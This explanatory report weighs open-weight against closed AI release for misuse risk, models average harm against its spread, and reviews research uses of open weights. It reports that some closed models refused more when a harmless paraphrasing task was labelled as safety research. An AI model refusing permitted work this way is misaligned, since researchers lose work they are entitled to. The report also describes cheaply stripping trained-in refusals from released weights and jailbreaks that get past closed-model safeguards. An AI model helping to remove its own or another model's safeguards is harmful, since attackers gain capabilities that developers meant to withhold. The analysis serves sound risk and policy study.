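# Open-weight release versus closed development: effects on the average and the spread of harm from AI misuse

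## Open and closed models, and what counts as misuse

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a language model that is markedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, after a pause for safety testing, the company released the model on the hosting site Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

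This was an open-weight release. Anthropic and OpenAI instead keep their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to them. The difference matters for misuse because an open-weight release gives attackers, defenders and independent researchers the same model at the same time, and the developer cannot take it back. People have argued since 2019 about whether open release makes the world safer or more dangerous, often with different concerns in mind. Some think of everyday harm and the cost of the research that reduces it, and others think of rare disasters.

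### Weights and degrees of access

A language model turns text into more text through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training examples. The trained weights determine what the model can do. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

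Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over a hundred experts. Someone who downloads its weights pays only for storage and for machines to run it on, though those costs are not trivial. At two bytes per weight, a common format, GLM-5.3 would fill about 1.5 terabytes. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German trade site, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum, which implies a heavily compressed copy and is still far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. But users can rent machines, and the model card at one point showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though this is not a count of people.

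Between fully closed and fully open there are several intermediate arrangements. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for its own use | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through a programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
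| Fine-tuning through an interface | Have the model trained further on their own examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

The important step for misuse is from fine-tuning through an interface to open weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. When a customer fine-tunes GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, OpenAI can inspect the data or close the account, whereas someone can fine-tune Llama 4 at home without anyone's permission.

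Companies and newspapers often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) keeps the term for releases that also include the training data and code, such as OLMo. Open source is rare by that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing parts matter much more to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model from scratch than to someone who wants to repurpose it, because access to the weights is the key to repurposing a model, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

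A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a developer has little means of enforcing it against users it cannot see. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

### Which safeguards survive release

Developers build some safeguards into the weights. The most familiar is training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took a similar step with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before it released the weights.

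Refusal training and data filtering both still affect a model after its weights are released, but filtering is harder to undo. Anyone who has the weights can remove trained-in refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train, and the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. If filtering has kept that knowledge out of the model, an attacker has to supply it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though they add that it may also damage useful abilities. Filtering also requires the developer to foresee which abilities will appear. Z.ai writes in its model card that GLM-5.3's skill at attacking software grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stages of training.

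Other safeguards work only when users reach the model through a developer. These include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai produced with the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that much existing guidance on AI risk assumes the developer can control access, watch how people use the model and roll back a bad release. An open-weight developer can do none of these. It also cannot repair a flaw for everyone, because users don't have to install a corrected version.

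Partial substitutes exist. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down harmful copies. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns are a real barrier to casual users but a weak one to motivated users, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

Closed models are not secure either. Attackers still get around the safeguards of leading models at a high rate, according to the evidence Bengio and colleagues review. But a closed developer may notice these attacks and can then change the model for all users at once. Open-weight developers also differ in how hard they try to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that Z.ai had released its model without meaningful safeguards. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, but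 they are criticizing this release, not open weights in general.

### Misuse and the people who commit it

Adversarial misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as fraud, break-ins, injury or killing. It excludes accidents. Tse and colleagues describe a typical accident, in which a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unknowingly weakens its refusals. Open weights also make such accidents harder to correct, but only an adversary looks for the weakest point in a defence and changes method after a failure. A safeguard that stops 99% of careless users may therefore fail to stop any determined ones.

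Much of the disagreement about open weights comes down to which adversary a writer pictures.

- A **novice** wants to do harm but has no training in the field concerned, and often cannot tell a good instruction from a bad one.
- A **criminal group** has working skills, some money and a commercial motive. It repeats whatever pays, so its harms tend to be frequent and individually limited.
- An **expert individual**, for example a trained virologist or a professional security tester, has the knowledge but lacks the colleagues, the time or the neighbouring skills that a large project needs.
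- A **state** has staff, budgets and laboratories, and may have capable models of its own. A public release may therefore add little to what it can already do.

Tse and colleagues argue that at the frontier the added risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. On that view, states and richer criminal groups would add the most risk and novices the least. This is a fair description of the full-size GLM-5.3, but developers also publish smaller models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as the main model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Novices also do not need to alter a model themselves. As Tse and colleagues observe, one altered copy, once shared, can give many people a model with compromised safeguards.

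The *capability floor* for a given harm is the least skill, money and equipment someone needs to carry it out. When the floor drops, more people can do it. *Uplift* is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with a model than without it. A model can provide large uplift without lowering the floor. For example, it might halve the time a professional needs for an attack but still leave a novice unable to get past the first step.

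*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what exists without it, given current defences and the textbooks, search engines, closed models and every earlier open-weight model already available. This is the right comparison for a decision about a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 3 percent over the level before it, each increase would look negligible, but after the tenth the risk would be about 34 percent higher than at the start.

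### The dispute since 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This became known as staged release. Some researchers thought it was a sensible precaution, while others thought the model was harmless and the concern excessive. GPT-2 was very small by present standards, with about one five-hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3.

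OpenAI then kept its main language models closed for years, while other companies released the weights of theirs. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and continues with releases from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, carried it out. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA considered the marginal risk of open weights and found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to impose none for now, to monitor the risks, and to remain able to act if the evidence changed.

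In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that were its first with open weights since GPT-2. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned the models as an attacker might before releasing them, and reported that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The test was appropriate because anyone who downloads a model can alter it.

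In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came mostly from China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for defenders. Three days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably worsen the threat considerably. DeepLearning.AI sided more with Z.ai in its article, because early tests of other open-weight models suggested less danger than the alarm implied. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated banning open models that summer but decided against it.

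The leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, a publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the figure was 177 days. The lag depends on what is tested, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer one for GLM-5.3 on tests of cyber skill alone. The lag has not clearly shrunk on Raschka's scale, where Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, but the level of ability that becomes public after those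 few months has changed.

Each such release lets a university group study the internals of a model it could never have afforded to train, which lowers the cost of research. It also lets someone with hostile intent run the same model with its refusals removed, which may lower the level of capability a person needs to cause serious harm. Which of these effects is larger?

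## How release can change the average and the spread of harm in different directions

An open release could make everyday attacks rarer by giving defenders better tools, but also make a disaster more likely by giving the same tools to a few dangerous people. Average harm might then fall while the spread of possible harm grows. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens and which numbers it depends on.

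### A model of yearly harm

Take the total cost of all successful attacks in one year. Suppose that successful attacks arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and independently, so that one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each has a cost, or severity, X, which varies from attack to attack. If E[ ] stands for an average, then

- the mean of yearly harm is λE[X];
- its variance is λE[X²].

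The mean is λE[X], the expected number of attacks times their average cost. The variance is λE[X²], of which λ(E[X²] − E[X]²) comes from differences in cost between attacks and λE[X]² comes from differences in the number of attacks between years. Because the variance formula squares the cost, an attack that costs ten times as much adds ten times as much to the mean but a hundred times as much to the variance. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars, not squared dollars.

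The rate λ is the number of people able and willing to attack, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from these three quantities and the damage per attack. They estimated how AI changes each quantity, using both human experts and language models standing in for experts. All four quantities contributed to the increase in risk, and none was dominant across the nine models.

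Release could change any of the four terms in the formula. It may add capable attackers by lowering the minimum capability an attack requires, and it may add attempts, because nobody can close an account or cap usage when the model runs on a private machine. The chance of success could rise or fall, since attackers find more flaws but defenders with the same model may repair them first. A model might increase severity by helping a criminal group reach a larger target, or reduce it by helping a hospital restore its systems in a day instead of a month. Defence needs no separate term because it affects harm through the chance of success and the severity.

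If release multiplies the rate of every kind of attack by the same factor, the mean and the variance of harm both change by that factor, so they move in the same direction. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make an assumption of this type. They sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals to states, and assume that open weights double the harm AI enables in every tier, compared with public access through a programming interface. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, this raises the extra harm from $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion a year. They acknowledge that the doubling is a guess, and they count no gains to defenders. Under those assumptions, release increases both the average and the spread of harm.

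Release can move the average and the spread of harm in different directions only if it affects small and large attacks differently. There is some reason to expect this. Anterola and colleagues judge that defensive AI is most mature against mass phishing and common malware, which are inexpensive to carry out, while Tse and colleagues attribute the added risk of the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors, who can do more damage. But Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more.

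### An invented example

Every number in the following table is invented. Ordinary attacks cost $1 million each on average, and release reduces the number of these attacks by a fifth. Release also doubles the chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion.

| | Closed | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks in a year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
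| Mean harm from ordinary attacks | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Mean harm from catastrophe | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total mean harm | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Standard deviation | about $10 billion | about $14 billion |

The costs of ordinary attacks follow an exponential distribution, in which small costs are common and larger ones are steadily rarer. For this distribution, the average of the squared cost is twice the square of the average cost. A thousand such attacks therefore have a variance of 1,000 × 2 × ($1 million)², which gives a standard deviation of about $45 million. The catastrophe adds 1/10,000 × ($1 trillion)² to the variance, which by itself would give a standard deviation of $10 billion. Per expected event, a catastrophe adds as much variance as 500 billion ordinary attacks. Practically all of the spread comes from an event that will almost certainly not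 happen in any given year.

In this example, release lowers mean harm by $100 million a year and raises the standard deviation by about 40 percent. People living with the released model would almost always see only the improvement. The fall from 1,000 attacks to 800 would be obvious within a year, because chance alone typically moves the count by only about 30. The doubled chance of catastrophe would not show up, because ten years without a catastrophe are almost as likely at the higher chance as at the lower one. The probability is 0.999 if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and 0.998 if it is 2 in 10,000. Only after about 6,900 years would a record with no catastrophes be twice as likely under the lower chance as under the higher one.

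The comparison of means is also sensitive to the assumed chance and cost of a catastrophe. If release tripled the chance to 3 in 10,000, mean harm would be $1.1 billion either way, and at any higher chance the closed model would be better on average as well. The means would also be equal if release only doubled the chance but a catastrophe cost $2 trillion.

The same pattern can arise without a trillion-dollar event. Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage without AI among ten kinds of attack. These range from 80 million attempts to steal passwords and take over accounts, a tenth of which succeed and do $10,000 of damage each, to 12 attempts at compromise on a national scale, a tenth of which succeed and do $10 billion of damage each. If every successful attack of a given kind does the same damage and the formulas above apply, the highest tier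 of attackers accounts for 6 percent of the mean and about 90 percent of the variance, while the two lowest tiers account for 52 percent of the mean and less than 0.1 percent of the variance. If better defences cut the harm from the two lowest tiers by a fifth while successful attacks by the highest tier doubled, mean harm would fall from $500 billion to $478 billion, and the standard deviation would rise from about $14 billion to $19 billion. These results are only an illustration, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to the total.

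### When everyone depends on one system

The model so far assumes that attacks arrive independently. That is wrong when many organisations rely on the same software, and in that case keeping an AI model closed, rather than releasing it, could raise the variance.

Take n equally exposed parties. Each one's yearly loss has variance σ² (sigma squared), and the losses of any two parties have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when the losses are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The variance of the total loss is

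nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 parties and no correlation, the variance of the total loss is 100σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it is 3,070σ², about thirty times as much. The mean is the same in both cases because it depends only on what each party loses on average.

Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The mean total loss is $1 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, at least one company loses money in about 63 years out of 100, and more than five almost never do in the same year. If all 100 companies depend on one supplier and fail only when it fails, there is no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $100 million loss in the other.

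A closed model that thousands of companies use through one provider could be such a supplier. If release lets them run different models on different machines, the correlation falls, and so does the variance. But release does not guarantee this, because a hundred companies that all download the same open-weight model also share its flaws, and nobody can repair all the copies at once. The number of independent systems matters more for this kind of risk than whether the weights are public.

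### Bad luck and unknown odds

The invented example also treats the odds as known, which they never are. Two different things can make next year's harm hard to predict: luck, and ignorance about the odds themselves. The law of total variance separates them. If S is yearly harm and θ (theta) stands for the unknown parameters, such as the chance of a catastrophe, then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | θ)] + Var(E[S | θ]).

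The first term is the average spread that would remain if we knew θ exactly. The second measures how much the mean varies across plausible values of θ.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe after release is either zero or 4 in 10,000, and that both are equally likely. The average chance is still 2 in 10,000, and the standard deviation of next year's harm is still $14 billion. Only 0.02 percent of the variance comes from not knowing which chance is correct. The rest comes from luck, which no study can remove. But the decision depends on which chance is correct. If it is zero, mean harm after release is $0.8 billion, clearly better than $1.1 billion for the closed model. If it is 4 in 10,000, mean harm is $1.2 billion and release is a mistake. A study that found the true chance would be worth $50 million a year on average, because it would prevent that mistake.

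The real uncertainty about such odds is much wider. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people of various backgrounds by the shares who could make a virus, would try and would escape detection, then by the chance that an outbreak spreads and the deaths that would follow. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps to plan an attack. Without new countermeasures, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

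Hardly any year would see close to 14,000 deaths, because the number depends on chance. About 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and one that did take off would kill 2.5 million people on the central estimate. Limited knowledge adds a separate uncertainty about expected deaths, whose 90 percent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Forecasters disagree at least as much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, some with a strong forecasting record and others with expertise in virology or biosecurity, for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more. The last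 two figures differ by a factor of 200, whereas tripling the odds was enough to erase the benefit of release in the invented example.

Damage per attack may be the least certain quantity. Murray and colleagues found that their experts' estimates varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The variance formula squares the damage per attack, so an estimate that is twice too high would make the variance four times too high.

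### Heavy tails

For some kinds of harm, the variance is not a usable measure of spread. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls slowly as the values grow. The standard example is the Pareto law, under which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α (alpha) sets how fast that chance falls as x grows. With m at $1 million and α at 1.5, the average loss is $3 million, and one loss in a thousand exceeds $100 million. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, the chance of exceeding $100 million is about 3 in a million billion.

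A Pareto law has infinite variance when α is 2 or below, and an infinite mean when α is 1 or below. The variance calculated from any actual record of losses is finite, but it jumps each time a new largest loss arrives and never settles. Real losses also have an upper limit, such as the value of everything that could be destroyed, so the variance depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit. With α at 1.5, raising the limit from $10 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the variance by about ten and changes the mean by less than 1 percent.

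The chance that harm exceeds a stated level, and the average harm when it does, are more informative than the standard deviation. In the invented example, release doubles the chance of losing more than $100 billion in a year from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and the average loss in such years is $1 trillion with or without release. These figures are much easier to understand than a standard deviation that rises from $10 billion to $14 billion, since hardly any year's harm is $10 billion away from the mean.

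The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey from July 2025, used a measure of the first kind, the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, and at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The second forecast fell to 0.4 percent if developers had to keep the weights of leading models closed and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. That figure is for all these safeguards together, so it does not show how much closed weights would achieve alone. The measure also treats an epidemic with 100,001 deaths like one with 100 million, so it should be reported with the average death toll of epidemics above the threshold. If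 α is 1 or below, that average is infinite, and an analyst can only give the chances of exceeding several levels.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the extreme tail can outweigh everything else in a decision, even when the analysis does not start by assuming a heavy tail.

Weitzman begins with a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but supposes that people don't know its width and have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Each possible width gives a different bell curve, and the forecast is an average of these curves, weighted by how plausible each one is. The wide curves put far more probability on extreme outcomes than the narrow ones, so they determine the tail of the average even when their weights are small. That tail follows a power law, like the Pareto tail above.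 More data makes it thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's, because a limited record lacks extreme events.

Second, Weitzman assumes that the harm from each further loss of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get larger, their probability then shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, so expected harm becomes infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

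An analyst can avoid the infinity by putting a finite value on survival, but the answer then depends on that value, and the analyst cannot determine the right value from data on ordinary losses. In Weitzman's example, a society that values its survival at about 1,000 times yearly consumption per head would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a value of 100, roughly what studies of individual behaviour imply for a single life, the figure falls to 33 percent.

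Weitzman named biotechnology, pandemics and runaway computer systems as other possible cases, but was less worried about them than about climate change. The argument applies only where nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the total damage. Asteroids have a long record of collisions, and Weitzman thought natural selection gave some reassurance about genetically modified crops. Misuse of new AI capabilities has a short record and no agreed upper limit on the damage, so it seems closer to climate change, as Weitzman described it, than to asteroids.

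Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions. Either the tail must be very heavy or people's aversion to extreme loss must be very strong, and that aversion must also have no limit. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, humanity should pay however small the chance of impact, even if it were one in a number with a million zeros. This conclusion no longer follows if near-total ruin is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Nordhaus also looked at historical collapses in consumption and found no tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

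Another of Nordhaus's objections matters more for decisions about release, which is that the theorem does not include a choice between policies. A tail that stays the same whatever anyone does is no reason to prefer one option over another, so the tail matters to the decision only to the extent that the release changes it. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, holding one back may change the tail very little, however heavy it is. But if the release would be the only one of its kind, its effect on the tail may be the most important thing about it.

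Nordhaus also suggests a practical test, using the example of rules on how far from an earthquake fault people must build. Planners could work out the distance for an earthquake that comes once in a hundred years, then for one that comes once in a thousand, then for rarer ones still. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes. Someone assessing a release could likewise include rarer and worse attacks step by step and see whether the recommendation stops changing. If it doesn't, a single estimate of mean harm is not much use.

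### When spread should matter

A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only the average, so would choose release in the invented example because it saves an average of $100 million a year. A risk-averse one will accept a somewhat worse average for a smaller spread, as homeowners do when they pay more for insurance than their expected loss. How much worse depends largely on the size of the possible loss relative to the wealth of those who would bear it.

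One common model of risk aversion measures well-being as −1/wealth, which implies a degree of risk aversion that Weitzman considers plausible. A loss of L to a group with wealth W is then as bad as small losses totalling W × L/(W − L). If $1 trillion of damage is shared across $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, it counts as $1.01 trillion. Doubling the chance of catastrophe therefore costs the equivalent of $101 million a year, well below the $200 million that release saves in ordinary attacks. Only $1 million of the $101 million is due to risk aversion, even though the standard deviation rises by $4 billion. But if one country with $2 trillion had to bear the whole loss, it would count as $2 trillion. The added danger would then cost $200 million a year, exactly cancelling the saving, and any poorer country in that position would prefer the closed model.

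The spread of harm matters a great deal when a loss would ruin whoever bears it, but hardly at all when a large group can share the loss and recover. Sharing fails if the catastrophe strikes everyone who was supposed to share the loss, as a pandemic would. An agency that takes many small, unrelated risks can expect good and bad luck to balance out, but nobody can expect this from a single decision that could end in ruin, especially an irreversible one.

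Someone who gives every death the same weight can judge by the expected number of deaths, which already accounts for a small chance of millions dying. They would need to consider the spread separately only if a catastrophe could do lasting damage beyond the deaths, for instance by destroying a society's ability to recover.

A person can worry about catastrophe without being risk-averse. In the invented example, even a risk-neutral person prefers the closed model if the probability of catastrophe is above 3 in 10,000. Many people who seem to disagree about how cautious to be may instead disagree about that probability, and evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement.

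The remaining question is a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that AI companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they decide to deploy a model. Nuclear regulators and some other safety authorities make it explicit by setting two limits. They accept no risk above the upper limit. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. To apply this to open weights, a regulator would have to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, which is where risk estimates are weakest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that companies use such limits to inform their decisions, but not to determine them.

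## The case that open weights chiefly make security research cheaper

In the invented example above, release doubles the chance of a catastrophe. Many supporters of open weights reject that assumption. They think a released model gives dangerous people little that they could not get elsewhere, and gives independent researchers a great deal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers who could do serious harm already have other tools that work.
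2. Unskilled attackers mostly lack other things, such as money, machines or practical skill, so a model does not get them far.
3. Independent researchers mostly lack access to capable models.
4. Release therefore lowers the cost of research much more than it lowers the capability floor for attacks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) supply much of the support for the first and third premises in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but they do not draw the conclusion. They judged that for most kinds of misuse, there was too little research to show how much risk open models add. Nathan Lambert argued for the second premise in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects from the week Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), arguing that the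 harm a tool does depends more on its user than on its design, and that openness makes AI safer by exposing it to scrutiny.

The conclusion compares two savings, not harms. But if the first two premises hold, release barely changes the chance of a catastrophe.

### What attackers lack

Attackers were automating the search for software flaws long before they had language models. Kapoor and colleagues mention fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also note that the information language models can give about pandemic pathogens is available on the internet, and they cite two studies from early 2024 in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attack requires. Attackers can also turn to closed models, since their safeguards sometimes fail and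 a request to look for flaws in a program may be legitimate.

But an older tool is a substitute only if it is about as good. Lambert grants that a model like Mythos would give the best attackers better tools, and he finds the danger to computer systems more tangible than the dangers people feared from GPT-4. The first premise was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than for a model such as GLM-5.3.

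Lambert mainly argues that downloading a model is the easy part. An attacker also needs software that lets the model use tools, and enough machines to run it. Lambert guesses that Mythos has about 8 trillion weights, and that a model of that size would need on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at about $10,000 a day. Lambert calls these figures rough, but they suggest that far fewer people could run such a model than download it.

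That price would stop a bored teenager but not an established criminal group. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department attributes more than 100 break-ins and more than $100 million in ransoms to Scattered Spider, a loose network that includes teenagers. That is roughly $1 million per break-in, while a month on Lambert's hypothetical machines would cost about $300,000. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many weights as Lambert's hypothetical model and should be much cheaper to run. But the network's key members were especially good at talking IT support staff into resetting login checks, which fits Lambert's broader view that a better hacking model does not supply everything an attack needs.

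The second premise is plainly false for abusive sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had made it much easier for people without technical skill to create sexual images of real people. Many of these models run on a phone, and users share versions fine-tuned for the purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Lambert agrees that image models crossed a red line here. In these cases the model was the only thing most offenders lacked. Someone who wants to grow a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill, and someone who wants to break into a company probably needs less than that but more than a model.

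### What weights allow that a paid service does not

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, tested the third premise by reviewing 516 papers that mention one of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They found that 242 of these papers required the weights. They also read 137 papers whose researchers used closed models, and sorted everything the researchers did into eight types of use. Five of these, including compressing a model and combining it with another, require the weights. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require them, because closed services offer only limited versions. Prompting, which means sending a model text and studying its reply, doesn't require them, and researchers did almost nothing else with closed models.

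Examining a model's internals matters because its answers alone rarely show why it gave them. As a model processes text, each layer of its calculations passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Someone who holds the weights can record the activations, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This can show whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about models from papers at a leading machine-learning conference, covers both open and closed models. Most of its findings are correlations, but those that rest on direct observation or changing something inside a model come mostly from open models.

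Researchers can fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for any realistic estimate of the risk from an open-weight model. They also credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. The results can be useful to attackers as well as developers. Uren mentions research from May 2026 on how easily people can strip safeguards. Developers can treat it as a warning, but attackers can also learn from it that stripping safeguards is worth trying.

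Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment exactly, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3 percent used at least one that the company had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, all of the closed models used had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. The paper also cites a study that tried to reproduce 85 papers that relied on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them.

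A local copy also has practical advantages. Hospitals and banks can use it without sending confidential records to another company. Nobody can close the researcher's account, and no provider's safety filter blocks studies that need unpleasant output. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used models without filters because they were simulating human behaviour on social media, including toxic speech. Filters can also block harmless work. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test in which adding that phrase to a harmless paraphrasing task made some leading closed models of 2025 refuse more often.

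Open weights also make repeated runs cheaper for anyone who already has suitable machines, because there is no fee for each request. Closed services often limit how many requests a customer can send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such limits can prevent an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. The largest saving is still on training, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million in computing for the Llama 2 models.

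Weights are a limited research tool without the training data, because a researcher often can't tell whether a model solved a test problem or had seen the answer during training. But even people who emphasise the dangers of open weights value them for research. Stephen Casper, the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, covered the risks in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* but also said that the benefit of open weights to safety research was hard to overstate.

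### How much research uses open models

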